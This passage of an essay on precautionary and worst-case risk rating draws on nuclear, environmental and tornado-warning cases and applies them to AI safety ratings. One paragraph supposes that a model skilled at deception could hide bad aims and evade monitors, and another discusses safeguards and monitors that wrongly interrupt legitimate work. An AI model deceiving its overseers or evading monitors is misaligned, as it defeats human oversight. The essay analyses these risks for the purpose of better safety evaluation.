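In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject averaging altogether when the danger is ruin, a loss from which a system can't recover. A society that accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin and survives might accept another on the same grounds. Over 1,000 such gambles, the chance of ruin is about 10 percent, and over 10,000 it is about 63 percent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

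Small risks add up, which is a good argument against judging each decision separately. If AI companies released 50 models, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 5 percent, even though each release might have seemed tolerable. But a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run only if the risk per release doesn't shrink quickly enough. If each release were half as risky as the one before, starting at one in 10,000, the total risk would never exceed two in 10,000.

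Taleb and colleagues also argue that because ruin is permanent, its harm is infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But by that reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance, because both would have infinite expected harm.

They avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the principle to harm that could spread through a whole system. A pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment doesn't cause other people to do the same. Small-scale nuclear power carries mostly local risks, which they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because these can spread uncontrollably and breed with wild plants. In AI, this test would separate a model that could copy itself across the internet from a fault in one company's product, even if the fault could do serious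 damage.

Careful people can disagree about what would spread. Weitzman was much less worried about the same modified crops, partly because natural selection had already tried countless genetic combinations, and plants altered for human purposes seemed unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Taleb and colleagues also relied on natural selection, but as evidence that untested changes are dangerous. By 2024, Sunstein thought that both modified crops and nuclear power looked badly out of date as examples for worst-case reasoning.

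### When tiny probabilities take over

If the stakes are high enough, tiny probabilities can determine every decision, even when all the values involved are finite. Phillips-Robins describes a policymaker choosing between a pollution programme that will very probably save a few thousand lives and research with a tiny chance of preventing extinction. He cites Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction. On that estimate, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, so anyone who can describe a terrible enough disaster can justify a large budget. People who study existential risk call this problem Pascal's mugging. Nordhaus noted that under the standard utility function behind the dismal theorem, with no floor on consumption, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting Earth were 10^(−1,000,000).

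It is hard to say where this reasoning goes wrong. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than a certainty of saving one. A slightly smaller chance of saving many more lives seems better still. After enough such steps, the option that seems best has almost no chance of saving anyone. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain which step was a mistake.

In practice, larger claims often deserve less belief. A claim that a programme will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error. In some models Phillips-Robins discusses, credibility falls so quickly that the expected benefit shrinks as the claimed benefit grows. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add that a tiny risk from acting is often matched by an equally tiny risk from not acting. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy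 the world, but there is no plausible mechanism, so not dropping it seems just as likely to.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the mugging objection for AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny". That is a reasonable answer for AI policy as a whole, but it helps less with individual findings. One trick that gets a model to answer a forbidden question may add very little to the total risk, even if the total is 10 percent. A worst-case rater who sets no lower limit on probability would still give that finding the top rating.

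So worst-case rating needs a cut-off. A rater could set a minimum probability, or consider only credible outcomes, as Drouin and colleagues do. One practical version would require an explanation of how the finding could lead to catastrophe, with some evidence for each step. That would exclude most Pascal's muggings, but it might also exclude a real danger that nobody yet understands.

### The chance that a low estimate is wrong

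Sometimes a rater should move a low estimate upward for a simpler reason, which is that the argument behind it might be mistaken. Ord and colleagues point out that when experts calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, they have really calculated the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

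Suppose an analysis of a reactor finding gives an added core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year, which is just within Green. The analysis has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the frequency would be 10⁻³. The expected frequency is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. That is Yellow, two colours above Green, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

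Yellow is the best-estimate rating here, not an upwardly biased one, because the original figure left out the rater's knowledge that analyses like this one are sometimes wrong. Even a rater who thought missed hazards and false alarms were equally bad should use the corrected frequency. The correction usually raises very low estimates because they have little room to fall, lowers extremely high ones because they have little room to rise, and hardly changes moderate ones.

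One in a hundred is a reasonable error rate to assume. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, although lives depend on it. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Using pessimistic values in that model would not necessarily have made up for the missing reaction, and a bounding analysis can fail in the same way.

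Particle physics provides the clearest examples. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total chance of disaster would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times his upper limit.

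An earlier collider in New York State had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument. The physicists had treated Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions were safe, but nobody would be alive to notice if Earth hadn't survived. The researchers' corrected analysis still put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original limit. Finding a flaw in a safety argument therefore shows that the argument didn't establish its low figure, not that the danger is greater than people thought.

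A second, independent argument can remove much of the doubt. If another analysis of the reactor finding also gave 10⁻⁶ and had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that both were wrong. The total would fall to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just above the limit for Green. Two analyses that share data or assumptions would help less. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team attempt an objective assessment while another tries to demonstrate the danger.

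The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. If it were 10⁻⁴ in the reactor example instead of 10⁻³, the total would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the finding would be White. Ord and colleagues admit that people often have very little idea what this number should be, so the correction still depends on an unknown probability, though it does make clear which assumption needs defending.

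For AI, the correction may well be large. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology filters suggests that mistakes in AI safety arguments are more common than one in a thousand. The increase in the company's misalignment rating can also be read partly as such a correction, though outsiders can't tell how much of it was deliberate margin. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by publishing its estimates of how likely its argument is to be wrong and how large the risk would be if it were. If it then raised the rating again because the analysis might be mistaken, readers could see that it was counting the same doubt twice.

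## The objection that precaution contradicts itself

A high rating can also do harm, for example by delaying a product that would have saved lives. Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that its strong form forbids every option, including inaction, because each one creates some risk (*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003).

### Which principle he attacks

The precautionary principle has no agreed wording, but most discussions refer to two texts. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 UN conference, covers threats of serious or irreversible damage. It says "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to delay cost-effective protection of the environment. The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. It calls for precautions even when cause and effect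 are not fully established scientifically, and it places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public".

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, treats Rio as a weak version of the precautionary principle and Wingspread as a strong one. He accepts the weak version, which he considers close to a truism, but objects to a principle that requires regulation whenever a possible risk to health, safety or the environment has minimal scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

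That is somewhat stronger than the Wingspread statement itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the rest of the statement, which also requires decision makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. They would then at least have to consider what harm a precaution might cause.

### How precaution creates risk

Sunstein describes several ways in which a precaution can endanger people. It may deprive them of something useful, as when long drug trials keep a good medicine from patients. It may push them towards a substitute with its own dangers, such as coal in place of nuclear power. Its cost may also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

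One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between about five and 112 lives. By one disputed estimate, every $7.25 million spent on regulation causes one death by making people poorer. If so, the stricter limit might have caused about 28 deaths a year. It might also have led some people to use private wells with even more arsenic in them. Because both limits carry a plausible risk of death, the strong principle forbids both.

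A regulator who compared the worst cases could still choose a limit. Leaving out the wells, 112 people might die under the old limit and 28 under the new one, so maximin favours the new one. The strong principle doesn't allow this comparison, because it forbids any option with a plausible risk. Sunstein accepts that maximin is a different rule, which people should judge on its merits. Worst-case rating is more like maximin than like the principle he attacks, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to it.

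It can also be unclear which assumption is the cautious one. The US Environmental Protection Agency assumes by default that a toxic substance does harm in proportion to the dose, however small. But some evidence suggests that many substances harmful in large amounts are beneficial in small ones. If that is true of a substance, removing the last traces of it could make people less healthy.

### Why the principle seems to give guidance

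If the strong principle forbids everything, it is odd that so many people find it helpful. Sunstein argues that they do because they apply it only to the risks they notice, and he names several biases that affect what they notice.

People notice a danger more easily when examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. For example, air travel worries the public more than heat waves do. People also neglect probability when an outcome is frightening enough. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people took precautions, such as extra driving, that Sunstein thinks probably increased their risk.

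Loss aversion means that people mind losing something more than missing an equal gain. It makes the side effects of a new drug seem worse than the deaths of patients waiting for it. Many people also believe that nature is benevolent, so they see new technology as the main source of danger and overlook the natural hazards it might reduce. Sunstein adds "system neglect", the tendency to look at one problem and miss a regulation's effects elsewhere.

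These biases may explain why people don't see the contradiction, but they don't show that any particular precaution is a mistake. Sunstein also accepts that some biases lead people to underestimate risks. Officials may ignore distant risks, and people are often too optimistic or play down a danger because thinking about it makes them anxious. A rater who wants to correct for bias therefore has to work out which biases affect the case, and the correction could go in either direction.

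Sunstein concludes more generally that no society can be highly precautionary about every risk. When he was writing, Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef and less cautious about mad cow disease. He thinks this selectivity is logically unavoidable, and that it therefore makes little sense to call one country "more precautionary" than another.

### Peterson's theorem

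In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued formally that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. He showed that even a version he thought too weak for any supporter to reject conflicts with three other conditions. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out this version and the three conditions. Peterson calls catastrophic outcomes "fatal", though they need not involve deaths.

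- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other act. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- The Archimedean condition: if an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better ordinary outcome, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome will exactly make up for it.
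- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, people should not prefer the other.
- Total order: people can rank all the acts, and their rankings never go round in a circle.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with two sets of probabilities. Suppose that only the worst outcome, −10, is fatal.

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
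| First act | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second act | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both acts have an average value of zero, so they are equally good. The second is less likely to produce the best outcome, but its lower chance of disaster exactly makes up for that. According to the precaution condition, however, people should prefer the second act because it is 10 percentage points less likely to be fatal. The second act would then be both better than the first and equally good, which is impossible.

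Most of the conflict is between the first two conditions. Under the Archimedean condition, there is always some rate at which ordinary benefits offset catastrophic risk. Under the precaution condition, a large enough difference in catastrophic risk decides the choice, whatever the benefits. Peterson thought the three conditions other than precaution were reasonable, so he rejected the precautionary principle as a decision rule. He still allowed that it might guide people's beliefs or put general limits on how they make decisions.

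Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the argument but rejects two of its conditions. He objects to the Archimedean condition because a fatal outcome is, by definition, one that ordinary benefits can't make up for. Someone who accepts the precautionary principle in Peterson's sense has already denied that benefits can offset such an outcome, so the contradiction is no surprise.

He also objects to Peterson's precaution condition, which compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a team has to repair a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one method kills the team in a single scenario with a probability of 10 percent, and the other kills them in five scenarios with a probability of 4 percent each. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 4 is less than 10, even though that method is twice as likely to kill the team. Correcting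 this flaw wouldn't remove the conflict in the table, because each act there has only one fatal outcome.

Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that the theorem assumes people can list the possible outcomes. Precaution may matter most when they can't, as when nobody foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. The philosopher Rush Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, replies that the principle has no interesting application without at least a provisional description of the outcomes. He also proves more general versions of Peterson's results that hold even if people can't compare some of the values and likelihoods, so defenders can't answer those results just by pointing out that some outcomes are hard to compare.

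### The price of giving catastrophe priority

Some defenders accept that nothing can make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. The philosophers Daniel Steel, Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches propose a rule that first minimises the probability of catastrophe and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. Under this rule, the two acts in the table are not equally good, so it selects the second without contradiction. The rule satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, which requires Archimedean trade-offs.

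But it would make the same choice if the second act lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 25 to 24.999 percent and had no chance of the best outcome. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, finds such absolute priority hard to believe and shows that it also causes trouble wherever harm comes in degrees.

He imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic. It has defined a catastrophe as a certain number of patients in intensive care. All its health experts agree that, without a lockdown, the number will stay at least one below that limit, and the government decides that the economic gain is worth it. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives late and predicts one more patient. There is now some chance of catastrophe, so no economic gain, however large, can justify avoiding a lockdown.

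Making the limit vague doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 patients is clearly not a catastrophe and 10,000 clearly is, but no single extra patient turns one into the other. The government could then accept each additional patient for a large enough economic gain and arrive at 10,000. Its choices would be circular, because it would choose 1,000 over 10,000 if it compared the two directly. Stefánsson argues that a rule that avoids both circular choices and a sharp limit can leave a government with no permissible option, which is the paralysis Sunstein described.

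Stefánsson grants that the rule may make more sense for harms that either happen or don't, such as human extinction. It may also work better in practice than trying to calculate with probabilities nobody has. But safety ratings often divide a continuous scale into levels, as the NRC's colours do. A rater who gave absolute priority to avoiding the top level would have to treat a tiny difference near that level's lower limit as more important than any difference elsewhere.

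### Sandin's and Steel's replies

Four years before his theorem, Peterson had defended the principle with Sandin and other colleagues in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002). They consider an imaginary food colouring that gives people a one in 10¹⁹ lifetime chance of cancer. Critics had argued that the principle would ban it. Sandin and colleagues reply that supporters can require a certain strength of evidence before applying the principle, as a 1985 Swedish law on chemicals did, or ignore risks below some minimum probability.

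Critics object that precautions create new risks. Some defenders of the precautionary principle reply that any decision rule gives bad advice if people define the problem too narrowly. A government that maximises expected utility may also ban a pesticide and cause a famine if it considers only the pesticide's environmental effects. These defenders recommend applying the principle to the precautions themselves.

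This advice is sensible, but following it also causes the paralysis. If both the pesticide and the famine are serious enough to trigger the principle, applying it to both forbids both using the pesticide and banning it. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, makes the same objection to requiring a minimum probability, which doesn't help when the harms on both sides are likelier than that minimum. The contradiction can also appear within a single, broadly framed decision, so narrow framing isn't the whole problem.

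In Steel's own solution, each version of the precautionary principle combines a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution, and people can adjust all three to suit the case. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version used to justify it does not also recommend against it, and efficient if no cheaper precaution passes that test.

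One version of the precautionary principle is "restrict any activity that could plausibly cause a catastrophe". It applies to greenhouse gas emissions, because climate change could severely harm many millions of people. It doesn't apply to a carbon tax that would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, because Steel does not consider that loss a catastrophe. The tax is therefore consistent with this version. Banning nuclear power and burning coal instead would not be, since the coal would add to the emissions it restricts.

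Consistency removes the contradiction, but much then depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Neil Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that Steel doesn't define the term or explain how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. In a case Stewart mentions, slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction, or it might delay great improvements in millions of lives. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, Steel's principle could recommend slowing the research. If the delay counts too, the same version of the principle can't consistently recommend it, and someone has to choose another version or decide some other way.

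Steel also disputes that the weak version is trivial. He reads it as a requirement to avoid any decision rule that leads to inaction whenever the science is uncertain. That would exclude a cost-benefit analysis that can't begin without precise probabilities. Sunstein himself cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly action on global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem, so not everyone accepts even the weak version.

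For ratings, the weak version means that a lack of proof is not enough reason to leave a finding at a low level. It doesn't determine how much higher the rating should be.

### What happens when the principle only sets a rating

A rating rule doesn't have to forbid anything. A worst-case rule always gives exactly one rating, because one of the levels that the evidence hasn't ruled out is always the highest. An evaluator could even rate both releasing a model and withholding it at the top level, which would only mean that neither was clearly safe.

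Sunstein's advice for the weak version resembles a rating scale. He suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The lower steps impose relatively little burden, so caution there is unlikely to create a danger as large as the one it addresses.

The contradiction returns when a high rating automatically stops something useful. Suppose an AI model is good at finding software flaws, and releasing it fully carries a 3 percent chance of a catastrophic attack. Withholding it carries a 2 percent chance, because defenders won't find the flaws in their own software in time. Releasing it only to vetted defenders carries a 1 percent chance. A rule against any option with more than a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe forbids all three. A limit of 1.5 percent would allow only the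 restricted release.

So paralysis depends on where the limit is and which options are available. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's critique assumes the risks of acting and not acting are about equal, which they usually aren't. That is a good reason to expect a way to avoid paralysis in most cases, but finding it requires comparing the risks on both sides. Sunstein thinks a principle that balances risks is sensible, though much less distinctive, and he accepts narrower principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm.

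Among AI developers, OpenAI came closest to an automatic stop. Its 2025 rule barred further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards. But OpenAI could meet that condition, and Astra's release came within a month of the first warning. Even so, the limits on Astra's cyber features hindered defenders.

OpenAI's levels describe the harm a model could do but not the harm of withholding it. Anyone who reads only the rating will miss the second kind of harm, even if they have none of the biases Sunstein describes. This part of his critique still holds, and it applies to best-estimate ratings as well as precautionary ones. A developer could address it by giving whoever decides on the release a separate estimate of the harm a delay would cause.

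If the rating alone determines the response, the harm from delay has to count as part of the harm from a false alarm. Suppose that wrongly delaying a model would do a tenth as much harm as wrongly releasing it. The ratio of the two harms is then 10, which is enough for a Yellow rating but not a Red one in the earlier reactor example. In this case, Sunstein's objection supports a smaller upward bias that shrinks as the harm from delay grows.

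Sunstein also borrows an objection from the legal scholar Richard Stewart that applies even when a rating forbids nothing. Worst-case assumptions inflate the risks that people understand least, so those risks take up too much of a regulator's resources. Suppose one finding has between a 0.5 and a 1.5 percent chance of leading to severe harm, with a best estimate of 1 percent. Another has between a 0 and a 5 percent chance, with a best estimate of 0.5 percent. A worst-case rule ranks the second finding higher. It may be right to study the second finding first, because there is more to learn about it, but a team that can fix only one would probably do better to fix the first.

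## What rating upward does to a rating system

A regulator or a safety team may have to rate hundreds of findings, and each rating may combine several uncertain estimates. A margin that is sensible for one estimate can have unintended effects when raters add it to every estimate.

### Margins multiply

A risk estimate is often several factors multiplied together. The radiation dose from a leak, for example, depends on how much material is present, what fraction escapes and how much of that the filters let through. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, points out that an analyst who makes each factor ten times worse than its best estimate gets a dose 1,000 times the best estimate.

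The result has a much larger margin than its inputs, which the analyst may not realize. If the factors are independent, log-normal and equally uncertain, setting each of n factors at its 95th percentile puts their product 1.645 × √n standard deviations above its median on a logarithmic scale. With three factors, that is 2.85 standard deviations, or about the 99.8th percentile. The chance that the estimate is too low is then about 0.2 percent, compared with 5 percent for each input.

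The table assumes that each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median. The last three columns are multiples of the median result.

| Factors | Percentile reached | Analyst's estimate | True 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 99th | 100 | 26 | 7 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1,000 | 54 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 100,000 | 172 | 134 |

Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, found that reasonable margins turn into extreme ones faster than expert analysts expect.

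Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, described how cautious assumptions compounded in cancer risk estimates at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its analysts often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. For some estimates, they assumed that a person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones, and used the results from the most sensitive strain. Each choice might look prudent, but when five factors are multiplied together, doubling each one makes the estimate 32 times too high. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, other experts tried two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

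Under Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated sites, the EPA had decided that no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people exposed at a site should face a cancer risk above the clean-up goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that the agency's guidance had analysts combine so many cautious assumptions that the clean-ups would protect people far more than the agency had chosen to.

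The Safety Case Forum warns that too much caution, like too little, "can be the enemy of safety". An overcautious analysis may require extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to radiation, or delay the dismantling of a hazardous building. At one plant, designers gave a tank of hot radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. The tank got too cold, so the operators shut down two of the coils. Nobody considered that an unused coil might leak and fill with the liquid, which would then flow out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil. Reviewers later noticed the danger during a safety review, before this happened. Nuclear operators have an interest in this argument because less demanding analyses save them money, but the coils do show how a margin can create a hazard.

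Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk is also a product of three factors, so it could compound in the same way. But the factors may not be independent, because a model that is good at deception might be more likely to hide bad aims, more harmful if it has them, and better at evading monitors. If three factors always rose and fell together, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of the product. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would give about the 98th. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments*, a 1995 symposium paper, similarly notes that simulations run without information about such correlations can be too optimistic.

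A high percentile can also be less cautious than it sounds. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix by one member of a committee advising the EPA, explains that rare, very high values pull up the mean of a very uncertain quantity. If a log-normal factor's 95th percentile is about 220 times its median, its mean equals its 95th percentile. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of three such factors gives the mean of their product, which is also the product's 99.8th percentile. In the table, where each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, the three-factor estimate is about 53 times the mean. Compounding is therefore a serious error when analysts know each factor fairly well, but much less of one when they know almost nothing, which may often be closer to the position of AI evaluators.

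The remedy is to apply the margin once, at the end. Analysts can carry the whole distribution of each factor through the calculation and then choose a percentile of the result. The Safety Case Forum also has a shortcut that uses values near the 95th percentile for two inputs and means for the others. In the three-factor example, this gives about the 99th percentile, while using a 95th percentile value for only one input gives about the 96th.

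The National Academies appendix objects to multiplying a finished best estimate by a standard safety factor. The same factor would be far too cautious for some risks and not cautious enough for others, and analysts have to study the bad end of the range to know what people need protection from. The safety margin should therefore depend on how uncertain each estimate is.

### How poorly understood findings overtake dangerous ones

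If every rating were too high by the same proportion, people could still use the ratings to decide what to fix first. Nichols and Zeckhauser's main complaint is that the proportion varies. In their example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but cautious assumptions overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, so B appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides and the regulator bans B, farmers will use more of A, and the ban will increase the risk.

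As Richard Stewart objected, the margin is usually largest where people know least. Nichols and Zeckhauser's real example is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol. Critics worried that the change would increase benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the benzene risk from data on workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration, assuming that risk was proportional to dose. It estimated the lead risk only from effects seen at or near current exposures. It thought the cut might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease among middle-aged white men, but this estimate left out everyone else.

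Comparing the two estimates might have blocked a very good rule, but it didn't. Even the cautious benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations, and further analysis indicated that cutting lead would probably reduce benzene emissions too. The case shows how a distorted comparison could arise, but it is weaker evidence that such a comparison would change a decision.

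Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that regulators use the mean, as the NRC generally does. In one of their examples, the mean is a fifth of the cautious estimate but almost twice the most likely one. Regulators who think cancer is a particularly bad way to die should give those deaths more weight in their decisions, not change their estimate of the probability.

Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, accepts that conservative assumptions can distort risk rankings. Analysts commonly assume that someone lives at the boundary of a chemical plant, downwind all day. That may be nearly true at one plant, while nobody may live near another. If the estimated risk is 1 in 100,000 for the first plant and 1 in 10,000 for the second, the second looks riskier, although its estimate is less believable.

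But Finkel disputes the wider charge that risk estimates are generally too high. Analysts also leave out some exposures, such as the chemicals people breathe in when hot shower water evaporates, and they treat people as if they were all equally susceptible to cancer, like inbred laboratory rats. One group looked at about two dozen substances with reasonably good data on both animals and people, and found that, on average, cautious predictions from animals agreed fairly well with the cancer rates in people. The sample is small, as Finkel says, and the human data came mostly from fairly healthy workers, so they may understate the danger.

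This is a good defence against the claim that regulators exaggerate cancer risks in general, but it doesn't show that they rank substances correctly. Estimates can be right on average while being ten times too high for one substance and ten times too low for another.

Finkel also points out that best estimates can put uncertain risks in the wrong order. A lot depends on which best estimate people use. Take two findings with log-normal risks, in any unit:

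| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-understood finding | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Poorly understood finding | 1 | 8.5 | 30 |

Ranking by the 95th percentile puts the poorly understood finding first. Ranking by the mean puts it a close second, and its median makes it look almost negligible. If its 95th percentile were 50 instead of 30, its mean would be about 17, and a team that wanted to reduce the most risk should look at it first, even though it is probably the smaller danger. So some of the priority that upward bias gives to poorly understood findings is justified, and ranking by the mean would keep it.

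Publishing the estimate and the margin separately would solve much of the problem. The National Academies appendix recommends keeping the margin explicit and roughly constant, and also producing central estimates to be used only for ranking. An AI developer could similarly use its best estimates to decide which problems to fix first, and use the ratings that include the margin to choose safeguards.

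A published margin also makes later changes easier to interpret. The EPA once cut its estimate of the solvent methylene chloride's cancer potency by a factor of nine. But according to Finkel, other government scientists found that an estimate at the 95th percentile might have had to rise by half. Anyone who saw only the two official numbers couldn't tell whether the agency had learned that the solvent was safer or had become less cautious.

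AI evaluators often can't give a probability distribution, but they could still limit the damage to the ranking by raising unclear findings by only one level. Suppose a finding's best estimate is level 1 on a five-level scale, but it might be level 5. A worst-case rule would rank it above every settled finding at levels 2 to 4. With a one-level limit, it could only tie with those at level 2.

The one-level limit is crude because it ignores how likely the higher levels are. In the earlier reactor example, a rating one level above Green was best only if a missed hazard was between about 2.3 and 9 times as bad as a false alarm. A one-level raise is therefore more reasonable as a default than as a fixed rule, and a rater who wants to raise a rating by two levels should have to explain why.

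### What false alarms do to attention

If a rater gives the top level to 100 findings that each have a 2 percent chance of deserving it, about 98 of those ratings will be false alarms. People who know this may stop taking the top level seriously.

Researchers have measured this effect for tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent, an effect about as large as that of longer warning times. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes. They tried to control for other differences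 between places, but they didn't run an experiment, so unmeasured differences might explain part of the result.

Almost 80 percent of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. A local forecaster had no doubt that false alarms led to deaths there in 2011.

Hospitals have the same problem. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports that over 90 percent of monitor alarms in children's intensive care units have no bearing on the patient's safety. In psychology experiments, people who hear many false alarms quickly learn to ignore them or respond more slowly. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* describes a study in which nurses' response times rose by 15 percent with every hour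 of their shift, although tiredness might explain that as well as false alarms do. The nurses took 10.4 minutes to respond to most alarms, but only 1.2 minutes when the monitor indicated a lethal heart rhythm.

That last comparison is encouraging for rating systems, because the nurses still hurried when an alarm indicated an immediate threat to life, even though they had become slow to respond to alarms in general. A developer could try to get the same effect by naming the two kinds of high rating differently, such as "Critical, demonstrated" and "Critical, not ruled out". Both could trigger the same safeguards. The difference should be part of the name because people forget qualifications, as some did with OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT Agent.

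AI ratings are much rarer than tornado warnings, and many of the people who use them can read the reasoning. People also know within hours that a tornado didn't come, but they may never find out that an AI rating was too high. Trust in AI ratings may therefore decline more slowly than trust in tornado warnings, and more from suspicion than from experience. Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted, but did not measure, that some officials who knew risk estimates were inflated would discount them and rely more on short-term political pressure.

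Sometimes a false alarm is obvious, though. The Safety Case Forum describes a site where analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, so the operator installed an automatic lock to keep people out whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened. The lock worked, but there was too little radiation to trigger it. The Forum warns that such events can discredit the whole process of safety analysis.

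The safeguards that come with a rating can cause false alarms even when the rating is correct. OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, but warned that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity as hacking or unauthorized behaviour. According to Axios, this could slow, pause or stop tasks, including long-running tasks and those unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have to review the flagged action. If they use the model through their own software, the task stops.

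For example, if one task in 10,000 is misuse, and a monitor catches 95 percent of misuse but also flags 1 percent of legitimate tasks, about 99 percent of its flags will be false. Reviewers may then start approving flagged tasks without reading them. A developer could check for this by publishing how often its safeguards interrupt legitimate work and how often reviewers overrule them.

### Rewards for looking and for not looking

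Under a worst-case default, a model gets the top rating until someone rules that level out, so its developer has a good reason to pay for a test that could lower the rating.

The National Academies appendix makes a similar argument about chemicals. Over the previous decade or so, researchers had put much more effort into checking whether chemicals were safer than the EPA assumed than into checking whether they were more dangerous. A regulator that starts with a cautious assumption can use this motivation to show that chemicals are safer, but if its starting assumption is reassuring, it may wait a long time for anyone to study the danger.

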